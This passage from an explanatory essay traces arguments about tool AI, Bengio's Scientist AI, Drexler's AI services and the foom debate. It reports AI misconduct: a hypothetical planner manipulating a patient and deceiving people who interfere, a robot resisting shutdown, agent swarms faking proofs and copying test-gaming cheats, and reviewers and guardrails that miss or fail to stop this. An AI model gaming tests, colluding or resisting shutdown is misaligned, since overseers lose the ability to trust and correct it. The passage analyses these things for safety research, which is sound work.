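By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed mostly about how people would behave. Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no harmful side effects and never help to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought this was much more likely, though he also expected teams of people using narrow AI to make the institute's research obsolete before any AGI arrived.

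### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the public critique in 2012. He agreed that a tool might be the best design, but he denied that it was an obvious solution or that its builders could do without specialists in AI safety. He listed four parts of the proposal that nobody had explained: how the program determines what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds a plan, and how it explains the plan to the user.

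The missing planner is the most serious of these gaps. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, which is impossible for any large problem because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. The General Problem Solver failed for the same reason. Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can easily count the moves in a given solution but cannot easily find the shortest one. Researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves.

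A real tool would therefore report a good plan that its search method happened to find, and its choice would depend on that method as well as on the user's wishes. This undermines Karnofsky's claim that only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of current people and computers, because the planner would need them too. The criticism shows that we can infer little from the safety of the six simple steps about the much more complicated program that would have to replace them, but it does not show that the planner would be dangerous.

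Karnofsky's safeguard was a user who examines the plan and can reject it. Yudkowsky's point about checking also weakens this safeguard, because the user may have to take the plan on trust. If a user asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence.

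People can often test a result without following the reasoning behind it, which partly answers the objection. A laboratory can make the protein and try it on cells. Testing doesn't help with a plan that people can try only once, such as a new strategy in a war.

Yudkowsky warned that if we tried to solve the problem by telling the program to prefer plans that people understand, it would choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. He gave an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will soon die of it and that nothing can prevent this. It gives this reply because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

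This example counts against only a modified version of the proposal. Karnofsky's program scores actions and reports the one with the highest score, without comparing different ways to word the report. But the modified version is realistic, because developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for how its words affect a reader.

Yudkowsky's last objection was to Karnofsky's forecast. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that nearly all software works as Google Maps does, by making suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that computers move data around in memory, and cars adjust their fuel mixture, without a person's approval. Factory robots and share-trading programs also act without approval, because human advice would cost too much or add too little. He was right about software, and this is a good reason to doubt that AGI would be a tool by default.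 But it does not count against the claim that a tool would be safer if people built one.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and thinking that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He gave up this view as he got to know the machine-learning community and saw how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, singles out the problem of giving AI systems the right values. He changed his mind about how far to trust the experts' lack of concern, which does not amount to conceding that the pseudocode would behave like an agent.

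### Gwern's case that tools become agents

Even if a tool is safer, people might turn it into an agent or buy an agent from somebody else. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because agents are more useful and also become more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed. The table shows an invented case in which the software takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it.

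| Arrangement | Time per decision | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, with a check | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Software ten times faster, with a check | 11 minutes | 1.8 |
| Instant software, with a check | 10 minutes | 2 |
| Software ten times faster, no check | 1 minute | 20 |

Keeping a person in the decision thus becomes a greater disadvantage as the software improves, and the benefit may also shrink. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007 the human players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

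Gwern argues on technical grounds that the ability to choose actions also helps a system learn and answer questions. Suppose a pipe with 1,000 numbered sections has a single blockage, with wet sections before it and dry ones after. A program that chooses where to look can find the blockage in about ten readings by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. A program that receives readings from random sections would usually need hundreds. Gwern lists many similar choices, such as which part of an input to concentrate on, which examples to train on and when to consult a database. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

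The technical argument is correct about learning, but it defines action very broadly. A program that chooses which pipe section to measure, or which sentence to concentrate on, makes a choice but gains no power over the outside world. Many of Gwern's examples are of this kind, and Karnofsky could accept all of them in a system that only gives advice. Even if an agent can always hold back, it may not do so, as with the Claude models that attacked real systems in 2026.

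*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same theme, adds that a tool's best plan may include using the AI itself as an agent. If a user asks for the most effective plan within the available resources, the AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the best one. Tallinn's master program could therefore arise in another way, on the tool's own recommendation, though the user would still have to accept it.

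Events in 2025 and 2026 support the economic argument. The leading companies gave their question-answering models tools and sold the results as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, attributes this to business sense and user demand. The page takes a side in the dispute, but Karnofsky's prediction that developers would hold back has clearly failed for the kinds of agents now on sale.

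Agents can also work for a long time on their own. In the 2026 security incidents, the Claude models worked for many hours at a stretch, and requiring a person to approve every step would have slowed them greatly. Those runs were tests, so they show how long an agent can work alone but not how often customers allow it.

In some fields, people still work alongside the AI. Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the shift to AI that acts without a person, and the Swedish breast-screening trial fits this, since a radiologist still read every scan.

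The evidence for the technical argument is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing what to read or doing anything in the world. Yet the same models turned out to be good at behaving like agents. Gwern had considered hidden agency in a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, proved able to play the part of an agent. Removing the last step of Karnofsky's program may therefore not be enough, because a trained predictor could have picked up goals along with its knowledge.

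### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is trying to build a predictor that does not pick up goals, using a design called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its central component, the Predictor. It would have general knowledge and could forecast what people and other agents will do, but it would have no preference about what happens. They think models pick up unintended goals in current training because they learn to imitate text by people who have goals, and because developers then reward them for answers that people like.

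Their first remedy is to have software rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. The claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, for example, would become a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as observed facts. A person's plea not to be switched off would also be recorded as something that person said, and the Predictor would be trained to explain the plea rather than copy it.

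The Predictor must also estimate the probability that each recorded claim is true. It uses Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior probability and adjusts it for the evidence. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a certain newspaper would print it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Once the paper prints it, the probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If a second, independent paper with the same rates also printed it, the probability would rise to 90%, but a paper that copied the first would add no evidence. A model that only imitates text has less need to distinguish independent reports from copies, since both papers printed the same words.

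The ideal answer to every question is the posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the whole dataset. Training pushes the Predictor towards the posterior and must never reward it for the effects of its answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. Developers therefore could not train it on users' ratings, or choose between two versions by comparing their results in the world. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but training gives it no incentive to bring about one outcome instead of another.

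Some predictions change the outcome, which is the difficulty in Yudkowsky's example of the cheapest cure. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a 90% chance if the published forecast is 90% and customers rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the scaffold, their name for ordinary program code outside the Predictor. The scaffold must follow written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

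The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It compares the two on a logarithmic scale of odds, so a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts as about 2.3. If the rise reaches a set threshold, the scaffold gives no answer.

### What the safety theorem assumes

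An imperfect Predictor might still underestimate harm in just the pattern needed to get a dangerous series of answers past the guardrail. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group all the Predictors that could exist before training into bands, by roughly how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the greatest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

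The proof takes only a few lines, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and the main argument is about why C and R should be small. They expect R to be small because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent chance of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favour the rare dangerous Predictors.

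The argument about C seems stronger. Rewarding a system for its effects on people, which this design forbids, is an obvious way to produce manipulation. The chatbot calculation is much less convincing, because a neural network's errors are rarely independent. Several superhuman Go programs, for example, lost to the same trick. One mistaken idea about what manipulation looks like could likewise make the guardrail misjudge all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can directly calculate the true values of C and R for a real system.

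The proposal also depends on several things that do not yet exist or are untested. The paper states what the software that rewrites the training text must achieve, but gives no finished method for achieving it. The data must be informative and must not be selected to steer the results. With enough training, the Predictor must come close to the posterior and interpret questions as people mean them. Even a perfect Predictor would need an adequate guardrail, because many individually acceptable answers could together cause harm.

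The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that developers build around the Predictor. It therefore does not rule out the danger that most worried Karnofsky in 2011, that a person would use a powerful tool to take over the world.

### Whether a predictor could compete

Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that a competitive system has to act, such as by running experiments or searching for information. They would have the scaffold or a person do this and pass the results to the Predictor as new evidence. A learned component could choose which database to search, as long as it was rewarded only for more accurate predictions. But developers could not train the Predictor itself on the results of its actions in the world, because that would bring back the incentive the design is meant to remove.

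This answers much of Gwern's technical argument, since the whole system can still choose what to look up or measure. It does less to answer the economic argument. A company that trains its agents on successful results may get better agents than one that builds them around a disinterested Predictor, and the paper has no experiments comparing the two. A scaffold that acts on the Predictor's advice is also a version of Tallinn's master program, though it has written rules and a guardrail.

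The design looks more competitive as a safety check on other companies' agents. Bengio and colleagues allow for a scaffold that takes proposals from an untrusted agent and uses the Predictor to reject the dangerous ones. The Predictor would not have to outperform the agent at its job, and it could check each action much faster than a person, which would reduce the long delays that human approval causes. However, it would have to recognise harmful plans, even those that no person could follow.

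## Whether many narrow services can replace one general system

Bengio's design keeps broad knowledge in one model and tries to remove its reasons to act. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, had earlier argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general capability could come from a growing collection of AI services instead of from a single general system. Each service would do a limited job and then stop. People could get new medicines or spacecraft designs from the collection without building any one machine that pursues a long-term goal.

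### How a collection of services becomes general

According to Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a service is an AI system that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the service takes in a text, returns it in another language, and is finished. Translating well may require knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, so a service can have a narrow task but a broad domain. Such a service would lack many of the advantages of ACAS Xu, the aircraft warning system with a handful of inputs, and Drexler's case for safety depends mostly on the limits of the task.

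No fixed set of services could do everything, so Drexler included services that develop other services. These services would interpret a request, suggest designs, train and test a new system, and upgrade it as users reported problems. In a 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in the name serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

The collection also needs a way to send each request to the right service. Drexler suggests representing each task and service as a list of numbers, so that similar ones get similar lists. Real lists would have tens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a request has the list (0.8, 0.6), a translation service has (1, 0) and a summarising service has (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.8 for the translator and 0.96 for the summariser, so the request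 goes to the summariser. If no service scores high enough, the request goes to a service that builds new ones. Building one is slow and expensive, but the new service can then handle similar requests.

AI research is also a set of tasks, so services could gradually take it over. Better research services would produce better components, which would further improve the services. Drexler thought this could make progress extremely fast without any system needing to rewrite itself or have a goal beyond its current task.

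### Designing a drug

Nate Soares, a safety researcher, used the example of curing cancer to illustrate the danger of giving one system a very broad task. A superintelligence told to do this might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because the instruction doesn't rule out either. Drexler replied that nobody needs to treat medical research as a single task. Modelling cells, designing molecules and allocating money take different skills, and laws and institutional rules already require people to approve the riskier steps.

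The table shows how services might develop a drug. The division of work follows Drexler's general account, but the particular services, budgets and end points are illustrative.

| Service | Input | Output | Budget | End point | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search | Research papers and patient data on one cancer | 20 proteins that a drug might block, with evidence | 2 days of computing | The list is complete | Researchers choose one protein |
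| Molecule design | The protein's structure and the properties the drug must have | 200 candidate molecules | 10,000 processor-hours | 200 candidates, or no budget left | Chemists set the required properties |
| Safety criticism, by two services with different training | The 200 candidates | Two reports on each molecule's likely harms | 1 hour per molecule | Every molecule has both reports | Chemists choose ten molecules to make |
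| Laboratory testing | The ten molecules and a test procedure | Measurements of their effects on cells and animals | £200,000 and 8 weeks | The last measurement | A review board approves the procedure beforehand |
| Trial planning | The laboratory results | Three plans for a trial in patients, with likely benefits and risks | 1 day of computing | Three plans are ready | Regulators and doctors approve one plan or none, and patients choose whether to take part |
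| Trial monitoring | Patients' results | Warnings about side effects | 1 processor-hour per patient per day | The last patient's final check-up | Doctors decide whether to stop the trial |

The molecule designer's score depends only on the 200 candidates, not on whether it cures cancer. If they all fail, it does nothing more unless somebody orders another run. Extra computing power might still improve the candidates, so the service has to be unable to raise its own computing budget.

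Suppose the chemists notice that neither critic can predict effects on heart rhythm. A development service could train a predictor on data about existing drugs, test it on drugs left out of the training data, and deliver it to the chemists, who would decide whether to add it to the process.

### Why Drexler expected this to be safer

Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot resists shutdown because it would lose the chance to play future games. A service whose goal doesn't depend on anything after its current task has no such reason to resist, however capable it is. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows even a superintelligent system to have a goal that ends at a fixed time.

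Drexler also argues that pressure for efficiency keeps a service focused on its task, because computing time spent on other plans is wasted. Well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument is plausible for elaborate long-term plans but much less so for cheating. Faking a test result can take less computing time than solving the problem, so pressure for efficiency may encourage cheating.

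Services could also check one another, with some proposing solutions and others looking for faults. Suppose each of five critics misses a dangerous side effect 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it in about one case in 3,000 (0.2⁵), but if they are copies with the same blind spot, all five could miss it in one case in five. Drexler wrote that independent checks require diversity, and that collusion is harder among many AI systems that have different histories and objectives, make one-off decisions, and have little information about what the others have done. He also recommended fixed services that keep no memory from one problem to the next.

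Drexler's planning services, like Karnofsky's tool AI, let people choose what to do. They would offer several options and predict the results of each, and developers would not reward them for getting a plan accepted. Drexler expected AI to take over decisions that require speed, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile. But he thought leaders would keep control of strategy, where there is usually time to think, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options.

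Drexler acknowledged that the services would bring many risks. Criminals could use the services, companies could build addictive products with them, and anyone with good enough development services could have a dangerous agent built. He thought somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, and he hoped that security services would be strong enough by then to contain it.

### Why companies might choose services

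Drexler argued on economic grounds that customers pay for tasks, and that no single task requires every ability. A translator that could also do AI research would cost more to run and might translate no better. Developers can test separate components more easily and reuse them in other products. They can also pool experience, for example by training one driving system on data from a fleet of cars. People would guide development, since a product has to do what customers want. Drexler concluded that the incentives to build risky self-modifying agents "appear to be remarkably small".

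In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson defended this view by comparing AI systems to companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow that large. A firm tends to do a job itself when the job needs close coordination with its main decisions or a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying from somebody else is usually more efficient. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were predicting similar giants in AI while ignoring what economists and software engineers had learned.

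The comparison is relevant because the issue is how much efficiency people lose by dividing work among separate systems. But it is weak evidence of how large that loss is, because a developer can cheaply copy a trained model with all its skills, which a company cannot do with an employee.

### Arguments for an integrated system

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. Ngo's main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

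Ngo gave writing the critique itself as an example of a task that is hard to divide. It required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and this impression came from conversations and reading and kept changing as Ngo wrote. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. An integrated system could learn its own way of dividing the work, but people might not understand the result.

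Drexler had evidence that broad systems divide their work. In one translation network, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to several of the network's thousands of small "expert" networks. These came to specialise during training, although nobody had assigned them specialities. This shows that specialisation is useful, but it supports Drexler's safety argument less, because that argument depends on divisions that people can inspect and control, and these formed inside a single trained system.

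Ngo also pointed out that people use much the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, building one system that had them all and could learn new tasks quickly would be more efficient. Shah made a related argument from the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had outperformed systems that engineers assembled from separate stages. Shah therefore expected services to arrive first and an integrated AGI to beat them at most tasks later.

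### When bounded parts form an unbounded whole

Drexler argued that a group of capable AI systems need not act as a single agent, as some safety writers had assumed, because its members can compete and the group can lack consistent preferences even when each member has them. Suppose three critics rank plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no utility function matches the majority's choices.

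Drexler is right that a group of services need not form one agent, but people can organise services to pursue a single goal. In the drug example, suppose a company replaces every human decision with a program that accepts the top-ranked option, and adds a rule that keeps starting new rounds of research until a drug succeeds. Each service still stops on time, but the whole process has no set end point. This is much like the "master program" that Tallinn described in 2011.

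Ngo expected competition to push companies to hand decisions to AI. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company saves time by removing the executive, and it may eventually give the whole system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also thought that combining services for unfamiliar tasks would need an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans, which is much of what Drexler hoped to avoid.

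Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised a further problem in the comments on Shah's summary. A planning service may have only one day to work, but it could spend that day writing a ten-year plan to cure cancer that includes deceiving anyone likely to interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the service, and should be easier to deal with there, but he could not say exactly why. One advantage is that people can read the plan and reject it. That check is lost in the case that worried Dai, in which a developer in a hurry has the service write plans for other machines to carry out directly. Limiting the planner to one day does not limit what those machines do when they follow its plan.

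### Teams of copies

Drexler's forecast has turned out about half right. Teams of AI agents now do a lot of work, including AI research, and faster research has not depended on one system rewriting itself. But Drexler expected these teams to consist of different specialised systems. He wrote in 2019 that "generality is a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine how one system could generalise across all human knowledge. Most members of today's teams are copies of one general model with different instructions. Ngo and Shah were closer to the truth about this, although the copies usually work on bounded tasks, as Drexler had hoped.

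Drexler's argument that AI systems can check one another is weaker when the systems are copies. Copies have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Teams of agents also often keep a shared record, so each agent can see what the others have done. These are close to the conditions that Drexler said would make collusion easier.

A Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs shows how quickly a bad method can spread. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The technology site tbreak reports that the swarm "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by examining the fakes,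 warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

In another incident, bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of OpenAI agents, helped by a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop it. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

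### Experiments on how cheating spreads

Controlled experiments can separate the influence of teammates from an agent's own tendency to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. For example, if the program should double a number, the faulty test might expect 4 to become 9. An honest agent submits correct code and fails the test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent breaks the instructions by adding a line that returns 9 whenever the input is 4.

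In most of the team experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Agents could read their teammates' code and its labels in a shared record. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
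|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| No cheat, but a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer experiment is the most relevant to Drexler's proposal. The reviewer, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna, read the code instead of relying on the tests. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so a copy can be very good at catching this kind of misconduct. If the reviewer decided which code went into use, it would keep nearly all of these cheats out. But it was much less effective at stopping other agents from cheating, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

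Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission to copy a cheat. They may also copy it because the record shows them a method that passes the test. The results support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record labelled it rejected, but in the experiments with planted labels most still copied it.

Memory also affected how often agents cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the previous agent had seen the cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. This supports Drexler's advice to use services that keep no memory between problems.

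To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. No agent cheated on the second problem in these networks.

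Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the cheat was marked "accepted" in the record. In another, with unlabelled code, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second to two.

The results varied by model. About 80% of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed team might resist cheating better, but Vaid did not compare mixed teams with teams of copies. Most of the agents also had the same job, unlike Drexler's proposers and critics. The experiments are good evidence against relying on copies that share a record, but they barely test Drexler's case for diverse checkers. All the tasks were programming problems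 with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Vaid recommends running hidden tests and getting honest agents' warnings to the team before labeling any work accepted. Drexler's design would also give each service only the information its task requires, which could mean hiding rejected work from the other agents. Vaid leaves to future research whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

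## How deep learning changed the contest between general and specialised systems

Robin Hanson's defence of Drexler in 2019 continued an older argument. In late 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly argued about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve itself so quickly that within weeks, or even hours, it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely and Hanson did not. Much of their disagreement depended on whether ability comes from many specialised pieces of knowledge or from a few general methods, a question that later events could test.

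### The debate of 2008

Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, much as a self-improving AI might. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He later made the same point by comparing minds to cities. A city works well by getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest.

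Hanson therefore had some sympathy for Cyc, a project by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, in an attempt to build the kind of store McCarthy had wanted. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that with enough facts they could start to read and learn for themselves. Hanson summed up the lesson as "architecture is overrated", using "architecture" to mean a system's general design as opposed to what it knows.

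Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name inside a program with a random string. Deep Blue would play just as well, since its moves don't depend on what its programmers called the bishop. But Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become something like "G17 R4 G90", and nothing in the program would connect that with a city. Hanson objected that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if somebody replaced every word with a new one.

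Yudkowsky's evidence that architecture mattered came from biology. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A fairly modest change in design had apparently made an enormous difference in ability. Hanson saw this as a one-time gain that came when our ancestors became able to pass on what they had learned.

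If Hanson was right, progress in each field would depend on patiently collecting knowledge about it, with many firms supplying the parts. Yudkowsky's view implied that a simple general method could overtake centuries of expertise.

### What DeepMind removed from AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It relied on a good deal of human knowledge. One of its neural networks learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in online games. The programmers also hand-coded features of each position, such as whether a stone could escape a "ladder", a zigzag chase that beginners learn early. Another network estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead.

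In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which had a single network and learned only by playing against itself.

1. The network looks at the board, gives each move a probability, and estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).
2. A search uses these guesses to look ahead, and usually arrives at better probabilities.
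3. The program plays a move based on the search, and carries on until somebody wins.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses come closer to what the search found and to the actual result.

The quantity that training reduces is, apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a), summed over every move a

In this formula, v is the network's estimate of the result, z is the actual result, and p(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the network and the search gave to move a. Suppose the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, so z is 1. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks as the estimate rises towards 1. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 40%, training on the second term raises the network's 10%. The improved network then makes the next search better, and the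 cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee.

DeepMind went on removing human knowledge from its later programs.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Most hand-written strategy | Human games, hand-made descriptions of positions, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The human games and hand-made descriptions | The rules, and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections |
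| AlphaZero (2017) | The use of Go's symmetries, so that one method also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi | The rules of each game |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules it had used for looking ahead | The legal moves in the current position, and the rewards or final result |

MuZero had to learn for itself how each move changes a game. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that learned chess could not play Go.

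### How Hanson and Yudkowsky read the results

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. On Hanson's theory, accumulated expertise should protect a field from sudden advances by a single laboratory, but DeepMind had discarded centuries of Go theory and produced a stronger player. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He also conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself.

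Hanson had already replied to a similar claim on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that a small, secretive team can make a big leap in one product, but a nation's economy grows steadily because it combines the work of many teams. He compared a Go program to a product and AGI to a nation, since AGI would have to be competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. In 2017 he added that computer science had long had simple general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, that outperform people. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and said that most useful software still combined many tools in complicated ways. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the broadest capable systems turned out to be.

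AlphaGo Zero seems to be good evidence that hand-collected expertise can be worth less than it looks. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Go has exact rules, an undisputed winner and a nearly unlimited supply of practice games. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, and nobody could practise on that many epidemics. The design was simple, but training took a lot of computing power. The four Google AI chips that Yudkowsky mentioned were the number AlphaGo Zero needed to play. DeepMind used 5,000 to generate practice games for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

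### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thought Go was part of a much longer pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that researchers in one field after another had tried to build their own understanding into their programs, which always helped at first and later held them back. The breakthroughs came from general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning.

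Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" cites speech recognition, where systems built on knowledge about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract competed in a US government competition in the 1970s. They lost to statistical methods that did more computation, an approach that deep learning later extended. In chess, researchers who had worked on human-style understanding were dismayed when massive search defeated Kasparov. These examples suggest nearly the reverse of Lighthill's conclusion in 1973 that programs seemed to succeed only if their designers put in a lot of knowledge. Sutton and Lighthill could both be right about their own time, because computing power was scarce in 1973.

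Sutton himself says that his argument depends on computing power getting cheaper. A company that has to deliver a product in two years may be right to build in what its engineers know. Cheaper computing also does little for a field that lacks data, such as the study of a new drug's long-term effects, because researchers still have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results.

Even the successful programs kept some human knowledge. Sutton notes that the image-recognition networks of 2019 used convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of a picture. This builds in the assumption that an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues described a network that dropped most of that assumption. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million pictures, but better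 when first trained on 300 million. The built-in knowledge had compensated for a lack of data, which suggests that such knowledge is most useful where data will stay scarce.

Sutton's lesson is about general methods, though people often take it to be about general systems. Deep Blue won by search, a general method, but could only play chess. Even if Sutton was right, the field might still have produced many separate narrow programs, each trained by the same general recipe on its own data. Language models changed this because one training run produced many skills.

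### Why broad training produces many skills

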